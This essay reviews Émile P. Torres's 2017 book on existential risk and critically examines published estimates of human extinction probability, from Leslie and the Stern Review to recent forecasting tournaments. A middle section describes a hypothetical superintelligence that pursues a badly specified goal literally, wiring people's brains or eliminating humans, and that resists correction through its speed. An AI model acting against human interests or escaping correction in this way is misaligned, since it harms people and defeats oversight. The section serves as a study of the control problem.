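# Émile P. Torres's "Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing" (2017) and its estimates of the probability of human extinction

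## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks* surveys the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its future. Pitchstone Publishing, of Durham, North Carolina, published the 328-page book in October 2017 under the name Phil Torres. (The author is now Émile P. Torres and uses "they".) A bookseller's listing credits both Torres and the British cosmologist Martin Rees, but the library record lists Torres as the only author. Steven Umbrello (2018), reviewing the book in *Futures*, describes it as a primer for undergraduates, graduate students and scholars new to the field.

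Isaac Asimov published a book on possible catastrophes in 1979, the philosopher John Leslie published another in 1996, and Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković later edited an academic collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The publisher's summary therefore overstates the novelty of Torres's book by calling it the first scholarly survey of existential risks. The book does seem new in how much space it gives to the people who might use dangerous technologies, as opposed to the technologies.

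Torres wrote the book as an insider. They had founded the X-Risks Institute, under whose name they published papers, and were a contributing writer at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and existential risk. They also considered themselves a transhumanist, an effective altruist and a longtermist. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and longtermists believe that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres has since become one of longtermism's fiercest critics.

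### The idea and the field

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the 2016 paper *Agential Risks*, Torres divided existential risks into extinction risks, which would end the species, and stagnation risks, which would leave people alive in lasting deprivation. Torres compares this deprivation with life in present-day North Korea or in the Palaeolithic.

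The harm in an existential catastrophe must be permanent. A war that wrecked civilisation and killed billions would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count even if it killed few people. Human extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe.

Beard and Torres's history of the field up to 2020, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), dates the field's beginning to Bostrom's paper and divides what followed into three "waves". The first wave was based on transhumanism and on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. Its researchers classified risks by cause and looked for a point in each causal chain where someone could intervene.

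The second wave came with effective altruism, after 2009. It brought money, new research centres and the habit of ranking problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Many effective altruists ranked AI near the top because they thought few people were working on it and extra work might help, whether or not they considered it the most likely cause of disaster.

In the third wave, people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy asked why societies are so vulnerable to shocks. Many of them rejected the aim of maximising future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, over slow ones such as soil erosion and overfishing.

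Beard and Torres add that the waves overlap and that individual scholars move between them. The 2017 book is a fair example. Its author held the values of the first two waves, yet the history discusses the book's most distinctive idea, agential risk, under the third. (One of the two historians is, of course, placing their own work here.)

### Why prevention should come first

The field inherited from Bostrom a moral argument that relies mostly on multiplication. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds 10¹³ stars, and that the surroundings of an average star could support about 10¹⁰ people, which makes 10²³ people per century. If extinction would prevent all of these people from existing, then lowering its probability by one in a billion saves an expected 10¹⁴ lives for each such century, roughly a thousand times the number of people who have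 ever lived. Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

People who resist the conclusion usually dispute the premise, not the arithmetic. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that utilitarians should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people. On that view, the absence of those 10²³ people is not a loss to anyone.

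According to the publisher, the book concludes that avoiding an existential catastrophe "should be among our highest moral priorities". This is a milder conclusion than Bostrom's, and a person could accept it for the sake of people alive today. Torres explains the urgency in *The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity*, an extract adapted from the book and published in Slate. They write that humanity is gaining the power to take apart and rearrange the physical world, yet "we may lack the morality and foresight to ensure future human flourishing", a concern that gives the book its title.

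The extract also describes a "bottleneck hypothesis", according to which the danger will fall, perhaps to an all-time low, if humanity survives the next century or so. If the danger instead stays just as high in every later century, surviving this one gives humanity only a little more time, and most of the enormous future in Bostrom's sum never happens.

### What could go wrong

According to Umbrello, the book covers risks ranging from supervolcanoes and asteroids to molecular nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. Torres's articles from the same period sort such risks into three groups. *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, a VICE article Torres wrote with the philosopher Peter Boghossian, begins with natural risks: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, and pandemics. Historical data give some idea of how often a few of these occur. The article then turns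 to technological risks. Torres and Boghossian regard nuclear weapons as the greatest present danger, but think they may be among the smallest by the end of the century, because biotechnology and nanotechnology are becoming more powerful and more accessible to small groups and individuals.

The environmental group consists of climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Torres and Boghossian write that neither is likely to cause extinction. They matter because the drought, migration and political instability they cause make wars and terrorist attacks more probable, and so raise the chance that someone misuses a technology from the second group. *Agential Risks* calls them "context risks" for this reason.

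The book also repeats several estimates of the probability of human extinction and discusses eschatology, the religious study of the end of the world. Torres thought researchers should know about end-times beliefs because believers have acted on them.

### Tools need agents

Torres complained that most earlier writing on existential risk dealt with weapons and machines and dismissed their users in a word or two, such as "terrorists", "psychopaths" or "rogue states". In a passage that Umbrello quotes, Torres replies that a technology's capacity for harm needs "a complete agent-tool coupling". An agent is anything that can choose its own actions, whether it has a brain or a processor, and a tool is any technology that an agent could use for its ends. Agential risk is the danger that people or other agents will cause a catastrophe with a powerful technology, either deliberately or by mistake.

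Torres had been making this point since February 2016, when *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* called for a taxonomy of such agents and warned that nobody could accurately estimate the probability of catastrophe without one. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article for general readers, Torres illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. World A is full of weapons that could destroy everything, and almost every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World A is still safer, because its citizens are pacifists and world B's are psychopaths.

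*Agential Risks* argues that anyone who would deliberately destroy humanity must want every other human being dead and be willing to die too. Most of the likely candidates fail at least one of these requirements. States want to survive and rule. Nationalist and Marxist terrorists want to change the world, so they need humanity to survive. Some apocalyptic sects have sought mass killing and others have chosen mass suicide, but Torres finds no notable group that combined the two.

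That leaves a short list of candidates: apocalyptic terrorists who might come to believe that God wants everyone to perish, ecoterrorists who would eliminate humanity to save the biosphere, and "idiosyncratic" actors with a private grudge, such as school shooters. The article for general readers adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. As the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, a world without people contains no human suffering, so the view seems to imply that humanity should be destroyed. Torres's extract from the book also includes this type, under the name "misguided ethicists".

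Torres suspected that errors, which need no motive, might prove a greater danger than deliberate misuse. In Torres's example, 500 of Earth's ten billion people have access to a "doomsday button", and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody presses a button in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so catastrophe is more than 99 per cent likely.

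The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the individual chance is 0.01 per cent, the total drops to about 5 per cent per decade. Still, the structure of the example is sound, and it undermines the story of the two worlds. Nearly everybody in World A has the weapons, so by this arithmetic its pacifists would almost certainly blow themselves up by mistake. Torres partly recognises this, remarking in the same article that good character does not seem to prevent accidents. In a large enough population, the number of people who have access to the weapons matters more than how peaceful people are on average.

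Another limit of the framework is that it directs attention to whoever might press the button and away from whoever built it. Torres later came to a similar view. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) takes up the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe had happened, and proposes combining his approach with Torres's.

### Superintelligence as an agent

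A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field. Most authors treated it as a dangerous technology, but Torres classed it as an agent because it would make its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. In *Agential Risks*, Torres agreed with the experts who call it the greatest long-term threat to human survival. The book includes it among the major risks, but Torres explains the reasoning most fully in their articles.

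In the argument about superintelligence, intelligence means the ability to find the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. A very intelligent machine could therefore have any goal, even a silly one, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. It could also harm people without hating them. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site, which builders with nothing against ants bulldoze to make room for houses.

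Torres next argues that goals which sound harmless can be lethal if a powerful system pursues them literally rather than as its makers intended. Torres's favourite example is a superintelligence whose goal is to eliminate human sadness. The quickest way to do that is to eliminate humans. If the programmers ruled that out, the machine might fix electrodes to everyone's face to make them smile, or wire up the pleasure centres of their brains and leave them in a stupor. Another machine, built to solve the energy crisis, covers the planet in solar panels.

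The control problem is how to close that gap by ensuring that a superintelligence does what is good for people. Torres gives two reasons to think this is hard. First, people's values are more complicated than they look. Telling a self-driving car only to reach the airport "as quickly as possible" leaves out other things the passenger cares about. Second, getting those values mostly right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to the intended person. A superintelligence's speed would also make it harder to correct. A human brain running a million times faster would live through a year every 31 seconds and, by Torres's calculation, could complete the work of a doctorate in under five minutes.

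Torres's 2017 article, published the same month as the book, argues against the sceptic Michael Shermer. Shermer thought that fears of superintelligence project human drives, such as vengefulness and competitiveness, onto computers, and he cited the psychologist Steven Pinker to the same effect. This objection doesn't apply to the version of the argument that Torres defends, because a system can be dangerous without such drives, just as a heat-seeking missile has no feelings about its target. But the examples show only how a very powerful system with a badly chosen goal could kill everyone, not how likely anyone is to build one. Torres is not quite consistent about the risk. They endorse Bostrom's claim that the "default outcome" of superintelligence is "doom", and a few paragraphs later allow that it "could very well turn out to be an over-hyped risk".

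### Ways through the bottleneck

The book's remedies include "macrostrategies", broad tools aimed directly at existential risks. The extract in Slate considers how one of them, cognitive enhancement, would affect the two halves of agential risk. Torres takes radical enhancement seriously. Bostrom and Carl Shulman had calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos, deriving ten more from it and repeating the process ten times could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Torres calls this "a kind of eugenics", though one that does not violate anybody's autonomy.

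Torres judges cognitive enhancement "a mixed bag" as a defence against deliberate attacks. Pinker had argued that rising IQs made people better at abstract reasoning, which made them better at seeing others' points of view and therefore less violent. Torres doubts that greater intelligence would make people less inclined to carry out such attacks. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a Harvard-educated mathematician, and ecoterrorists are often right about the state of the biosphere. Enhancement might just make such people more capable. It would probably also speed up technology and bring forward the day when many people have the means to destroy the world.

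Torres is more hopeful that enhancement would reduce accidents, because people with higher IQs have fewer accidents and live longer. They admit that this evidence is indirect. It also fits poorly with *Agential Risks*, which had argued that intelligence does little to prevent mistakes, since humans are the cleverest animals and the only ones to have caused a climate crisis. For the same reason, Torres had warned that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident. Both claims can be true, since a clever person may be more careful with a given machine while a clever species builds more dangerous machines. But that weakens the case for enhancement, which would have both effects.

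The extract also discusses the philosopher Nick Beckstead's suggestion that broad improvements might shape the far future as much as direct work on particular risks does. Torres gives the example of relieving poverty, which might produce a generation of scientists and philosophers who find new ways to reduce existential risk. Torres's best guess combines the two approaches: a smarter and more risk-conscious population controls the order in which technologies arrive and eventually builds a superintelligence that shares its values.

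## Which probability estimates does it gather, and how sound are they?

The book repeats three well-known estimates. The philosopher John Leslie (1996) gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries, and the cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) gave civilisation a 50-50 chance of surviving the twenty-first century. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reported that participants at an Oxford conference put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent.

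Two other figures often appear beside these. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more. The Stern Review of 2006, a report for the UK government on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year. Torres and Boghossian's 2016 article in VICE opens with a comparison based on the Stern figure.

Four of these five figures are subjective estimates, which express how strongly someone believes an event will happen. The fifth, Stern's, is an assumption required for a different calculation in the review. None of the five was calculated from observed frequencies, as an insurer would calculate the chance of a car crash.

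| Who | Year | Figure | Event | Period | Method | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | 30% or more | Human extinction | 500 years | One person's judgement, starting from the "doomsday argument" | 0.07% |
| Bostrom | 2002 | 25% or more | Existential disaster | None stated | One person's judgement | Unknown |
| Rees | 2003 | 50% or more | End of "our present civilisation" | To 2100 | One person's judgement | 0.7% |
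| Stern Review | 2006 | 0.1% a year | Human extinction | Each year | Assumption for setting a discount rate | 0.1% |
| Conference participants | 2008 | 19% | Human extinction | To 2100 | Median of an informal poll | 0.23% |

### Putting the figures on one scale

The last column gives each estimate as an annual risk, the constant yearly probability that would produce the stated total. If the annual risk is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Stern's 0.1 per cent a year gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent a century. Leslie's 30 per cent over 500 years is equivalent to 1 − 0.7^(1/500), or about 0.07 per cent a year and 6.9 per cent a century. The Oxford figure covers 92 years and is equivalent to about 0.23 per cent a year, or 20 per cent a century.

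Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries implies a lower rate than Stern's 0.1 per cent a year, which would give a 39 per cent chance over the same period.

Converting the estimates to annual rates assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which Torres did not believe. On the bottleneck hypothesis, most of the danger falls in the next century or so. If all of Leslie's 30 per cent fell in the first century, his figure for that century would be three times Stern's. A constant rate also gives odd results over long periods. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving another 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. The annual figures are more useful for checking whether two claims are roughly the same size than for describing what anyone believed.

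### What Leslie, Rees and Bostrom claimed

Rees's figure does not really belong on this scale, because it concerns a different event. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, quotes Rees as giving our present civilisation a chance "no better than fifty-fifty" of lasting the century. Civilisation could collapse and leave billions of people alive to rebuild it. The book does report that Rees was writing about civilisation. In VICE, however, Torres and Boghossian list his odds straight after two figures for extinction, as though he had given a gloomier answer to the same question. Specialists have done it too. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review first published in 2020, describe Rees as considering the probability of human extinction. (Beard is the co-author of Torres's history of the field.)

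Leslie's wording is more optimistic than the book's. He thought the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". The book reports this as a 30 per cent chance of extinction, omitting the "perhaps" and the fact that 30 per cent was the lowest risk he had in mind.

Leslie started from the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from our place in the order of births. If you are equally likely to be any of the humans who will ever live, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not among the first 5 per cent. Since roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, you could then be 95 per cent confident that the final total will be below two trillion.

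Many philosophers reject the first step, because they see no reason to treat oneself as a random draw from all humans, including those not yet born. The answers also vary a great deal with the details. Beard and colleagues found that versions of the argument had led one scholar to a risk below 2.5 per cent over the next 5,100 years and another to 20 per cent over a single century. They rate such arguments very low for rigour, but accept that one can supply a "prior", a starting probability that a person then adjusts in the light of evidence. Leslie used it in this way. (If the argument is sound, it also makes trouble for Bostrom's case for putting prevention first, since it makes a future with 10²³ people per century extremely improbable.)

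Beard and colleagues think Bostrom reached his 25 per cent by starting with a prior from arguments of this kind and adjusting it for what he called "the balance of evidence", though he did not show the adjustment. He also gave no time period. A 25 per cent chance of disaster at some point is compatible with a very safe century or a very dangerous one, so the figure cannot be converted to an annual risk.

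Aird warns that many of those who made such estimates had probably seen one another's figures or talked to one another at length. The rough agreement among these people therefore should not count as independent confirmation.

### The Oxford poll

Torres and Boghossian call the 2008 poll "a 2008 survey of experts". Sandberg and Bostrom call it an "informal survey". They circulated it among the participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, which ran from 17 to 20 July 2008, and asked for best guesses about disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

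| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
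| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI is the only risk in the table with the same median estimate, 5 per cent, for a billion deaths and for extinction. This suggests that the participants expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. The pattern fits Torres's picture of a superintelligence as an agent with its own goal, since such an agent might have no reason to stop halfway. However, the middle answers to the two questions may have come from different people, so the table does not show that any one participant held this combination of views.

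The categories overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, and a war fought with nanotechnology weapons would count under two headings. A pandemic that brought down a nuclear-armed state and ended in a nuclear exchange might also count under two. The eight medians for extinction add up to about 17.6 per cent, and removing the overlaps would lower that sum. The overall median of 19 per cent may therefore include some risk from causes outside the list, or the participants may not have checked that their answers were consistent.

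Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some blanks may have meant zero, in which case the true medians are lower. They also mention unpacking bias, which makes a danger seem more probable when a questionnaire splits it into named parts, and the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Four days of talks about global catastrophes would presumably strengthen both biases.

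The report also gives no count of the people who answered and does not describe their expertise. People who choose to attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. Pooling guesses works best when people guess independently, because their errors then tend to cancel out. Beard and colleagues point out that independence is hard to ensure when people fill in a survey at a conference. The poll asked about deaths, so it could not measure existential risks that leave people alive. Several participants noticed this gap and wrote in a totalitarian world government as an additional risk.

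The smallest figures deserve the least trust. If someone puts the chance of extinction through nuclear terrorism at 0.03 per cent, the chance that they have misunderstood the problem is surely higher than that. The 19 per cent figure does not have this weakness, but it is still the median guess of an unknown number of people worried about extinction.

### The Doomsday Clock

The book also cites the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947 and resets from time to time to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The clock stood at three minutes to midnight when Torres and Boghossian wrote their article. In 2018 it reached two minutes to midnight, the same setting as in 1953.

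These settings record a group's opinion about whether things are getting better or worse. They are not probabilities, because a probability needs a defined event and period, and the clock has no fixed version of either. It also has no scale, so three minutes to midnight does not correspond to any percentage, and a move from three minutes to two does not mean that the danger has risen by half. Nobody can therefore combine the settings with the figures in the first table. The clock does not follow crises closely either. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although President Kennedy at one point put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Torres and Boghossian describe the clock accurately when they write that it "metaphorically represents" nearness to disaster.

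### How Stern's assumption became an estimate

Economists who compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the benefits a century later use a discount rate, which reduces the value of those benefits a little for every year of delay. The Stern Review gave future people's well-being slightly less weight because an asteroid or a nuclear war might prevent them from existing, and it assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of this each year. It rejected as unethical some economists' practice of discounting future well-being simply because people are impatient.

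At that rate, well-being a century from now counts for about 90 per cent as much as well-being today. At 1 per cent a year, it would count for only 37 per cent. A higher figure would therefore have weakened Stern's argument for acting on climate change, and 0.1 per cent may have looked like a generous concession to his opponents. But a high figure strengthens the argument that extinction is a serious danger, so an estimate that is cautious for Stern's purpose can be alarming when used for that one.

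Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Most of them worked at the Global Priorities Project, a group connected with effective altruism. Peter Sandman (2016), a specialist in risk communication, thought "suggested" technically accurate but misleading, as he explained in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*. A full-page pull-quote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* also called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person's chance of dying through human extinction was "more than five times" their chance of dying in a car crash.

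The Atlantic used the comparison as the subtitle of an article by Robinson Meyer, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). Meyer supplied the figures for the roads: one person in 9,395 dies in a crash each year, or one in 120 over a lifetime. In the article's first version, he wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the 0.1 per cent. A few days later Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, told readers of Fortune that the review's authors "believe" it. (Geier also converted one in 120 into 1.2 per cent, when it is 0.83 per cent.)

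The correction came quickly. A critic on Tumblr, a mathematician according to Cook's *The end is nigh!* (2016), pointed out that Stern had never offered the number as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project conceded the point in an erratum that linked to the critique. The Atlantic changed its text and admitted that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". Sandman noticed that The Atlantic's note gave 0.1 per cent as ".01" instead of .001.

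The mistake was the premise that the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic was sound, since a risk that high would be about 9.4 times the annual risk of dying on the road, and "more than five times" was if anything too low.

In their version, Torres and Boghossian are more careful about that premise, calling the 0.1 per cent an "assumption" that the Stern Review "stipulates". They also warn that "these estimates could be wrong" and that judging the risks of future technologies requires much speculation. Yet in their first paragraph they state without qualification that a person is at least 9.5 times less likely to die in a car crash than in a human extinction event. Near the end they again treat what they had correctly called an assumption as an estimate, writing that "the best current estimates" make death in an existential catastrophe more likely than death in a car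 accident.

This also happens outside the study of extinction. Sandman recalls that in 2004 a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. News media reported the result as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

Sandman thought the error did little damage to the 2016 report's main point, that people should prepare for unlikely disasters. Farquhar had told The Atlantic that drivers want airbags and wear seat belts even though a crash on any given journey is improbable. This comparison justifies some precaution against extinction but doesn't show how much is sensible. Carmakers can work out roughly what an airbag is worth because they know how often cars crash. The Stern figure had seemed to provide the equivalent probability for extinction.

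### Are such numbers worth quoting?

The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would take events that have been very rare or have never happened, so estimates of its probability are very uncertain whatever method a researcher uses. This might be a reason not to give numbers.

Beard and colleagues disagree. Governments and charities have to decide which dangers to work on first, and some technologies reduce one risk while increasing another, so somebody has to compare the two. People who refuse to state a probability still act on one, but it is harder for others to see or dispute. Numbers can also reveal mistakes that words would hide. If Leslie had written only that extinction was "a real possibility", nobody could have shown that his view was less gloomy than Stern's assumption.

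The main argument against giving a number is that it looks more precise than the thinking behind it, and that people remember it and forget the qualifications. This happened to figures in this section. Leslie's "perhaps" was dropped, Rees's "no better than" an even chance became an even chance, and Stern's assumption was presented as a belief. Beard and colleagues think reputation is partly to blame, since researchers who admit uncertainty seem less credible and those who set out their reasoning make it easier for others to find errors. They also observe that the media and policymakers welcome a figure from a famous academic, and that people often accept one well-known person's judgement more readily than a group's. They rate such individual opinions low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Yet 45 per cent of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective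 opinion, including every source on AI.

There are better ways to make such estimates. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers. None of the figures Torres quotes came from a process like this. By Torres's own standard, the figures were also flawed because none was based on a classification of the people who might cause a catastrophe.

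How much this matters depends on what the estimates are used for. A very rough figure is enough to support the book's claim that avoiding catastrophe should be among our highest priorities. If the true risk were only a tenth of Leslie's estimate, or about 0.7 per cent a century, the expected toll in a world of eight billion people would still be about 55 million deaths, not counting future generations. The true risk could be much lower than that. Choosing between dangers requires more accurate estimates, because the choice depends on the ratios between them. In the Oxford poll, the estimated probability that superintelligent AI will end humanity is five times that for nuclear war, but a handful of different answers on either question could have changed that ratio considerably.

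## How was the book received, and what has replaced its figures?

The book seems to have had only one review in an academic journal, Steven Umbrello's warm *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* in *Futures*. Umbrello praises the book's clear organisation, its range and its section on ways to reduce the risks. He calls the treatment of agential risk "a bold scholarly achievement", welcomes the discussion of religious ideas about the end of the world, and recommends the book as a work of reference.

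Umbrello's one specific objection is to the word "posthuman". Transhumanists use it for a being that technology has taken beyond human limits, an outcome they usually hope for. Posthumanism is a different, largely opposed school of thought. Umbrello quotes the transhumanist scholar Steve Fuller, who calls posthumanism "anti-humanist" and transhumanism "ultra-humanist". Umbrello grants that Torres uses the word only when discussing transhumanism, so the objection is about loaded terminology and doesn't affect the argument.

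He does not discuss the probability estimates, but he admires Torres's sentences for making their points without hedging. That style works well in most of a textbook but is risky for reporting a probability.

Umbrello was not a complete outsider either. He was affiliated with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which had described Torres as its affiliate scholar when it announced Torres's previous book in *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016). The review states that its views are not necessarily the institute's but does not mention Torres's connection to it. This does not make the praise insincere, but a more independent review would be useful.

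There is little else to go on. The physicist and novelist David Brin supplied a blurb saying that Torres "takes you on a tour of the new field of Big Risk assessment". A geology teacher whose class Torres had visited wrote a friendly blog post, Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019), but it concerns the previous book. When Ord and MacAskill (2018) discussed existential risk on stage in London, a year after Torres's book came out, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord named Leslie's book of 1996 as the best so far. (Ord was writing a rival, which he hoped would be definitive.)

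The book was meant for students, but two syllabuses from 2020 do not require it. *POL 444* (Montgomery, 2020), the syllabus for a course on global risk at Reed College, required nine books, including Bostrom and Ćirković's collection and a novel about a zombie war. The *THINK 65 Syllabus* required one book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and one by the physicist Max Tegmark. Two courses are very weak evidence, and other teachers may have used Torres's book.

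Torres's book is now hard to buy. The bookseller Lehmanns lists the paperback as out of print, with no new edition. In March 2026 an American site had two used copies, the cheaper priced at $40.01, compared with a list price of $17.95. A library catalogue also lists an e-book.

### A place to look up numbers

Some readers used the book as a source of figures. In 2018, someone writing their own book started a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. They had been telling people that humanity had about a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, but admitted that their best source was the informal Oxford poll of 2008. They asked what other sources they were missing.

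One reply quoted Torres's book for Leslie's 30 per cent, Rees's even odds and the Doomsday Clock. It gave a person who thought the existing evidence weak two more individual judgements, 15 and 22 years old, and a clock that doesn't measure probability. It did not explain how Leslie or Rees had reached his figure. The exchange shows how a survey of the field can keep old guesses in circulation, though one thread is not enough to tell how often people used the book this way.

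Another participant, an effective altruist for four years, was "thoroughly shocked" by the numbers and concluded that all other causes must matter far less than preventing extinction. Somebody pointed out that this conclusion also depends on how much a given donation would reduce the risk.

Gregory Lewis, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that the total risk mattered much. He thought the case for working on existential risk would be about as strong at one in 100,000 as at one in ten, and that people mainly needed to know how the dangers compared with one another. Someone replied that the total does matter. If it is near one in ten, reducing it is a good way to save people already alive, so the case depends less on concern for future generations. A person who cares about the far future might do better to improve it in some other way if the risk is near one in 100,000.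 The reply seems right, because the two levels of risk call for different work.

### Sorting the estimates

Another participant in the same thread linked to a draft of the review by Beard and colleagues. The last third of the draft catalogued existing estimates, and the person who had asked the question said it was exactly what they were looking for. But Beard then joined the discussion and said the work had left an overwhelming sense that it is "sometimes best not to put this kind of number on risks". Beard worried that even when researchers give an honest range, commentators pick one figure and drop the rest.

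The published review covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rates ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to decision-makers. Each method rates low on at least one of these criteria. Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, rates highest on every criterion except ease of use, where it rates very low. Simple opinion surveys like the Oxford poll rate medium for rigour and low for handling of uncertainty.

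Calculated estimates can still disagree. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues' main complaint, though, is that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist.

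Michael Aird drew on their catalogue for his 2020 database. Aird records what each person was estimating, over what period and in what words, and whether he had properly read the source himself, which he had not for Leslie and Rees. He leaves out Stern's figure because "it was not actually meant as an estimate". He keeps some very casual estimates but includes their caveats. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's entry of about 10 per cent comes with the remark "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

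In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post announcing the project, Aird said that most of his readers had probably seen figures from the Oxford poll, and that these figures had probably influenced his own choice of career. He hoped that a wide range of estimates would stop people from anchoring on one. He also noted that the poll had only 13 participants, a detail that appears in Beard and colleagues' appendix but not in the original report. If all of them answered the question about extinction, the poll's 19 per cent figure is the seventh-highest answer.

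### The newer figures

Aird expected Ord's estimates to become the next figures that everyone repeated. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human values at about one in ten. He warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, since he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. Like Leslie's and Rees's estimates, they are one person's judgement, but Ord defined the event, gave a period and broke the risk down by cause.

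When Beard and colleagues wrote, no superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods) had tried to predict human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters and specialists together from June to October 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

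In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, meaning a lasting loss of human control over the future. In May and June, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey asked about two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

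| Who | Event | Period | Any cause | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | – | – |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more | – | – |
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 5% | 26% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 17% | 10% | 60% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 3% | 50% |
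| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | To 2100 | 20% | 12% | 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | To 2100 | 9% | 2.1% | 24% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | – | – |
| AI experts, mid-2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | To 2100 | 15% | 10% | 67% |

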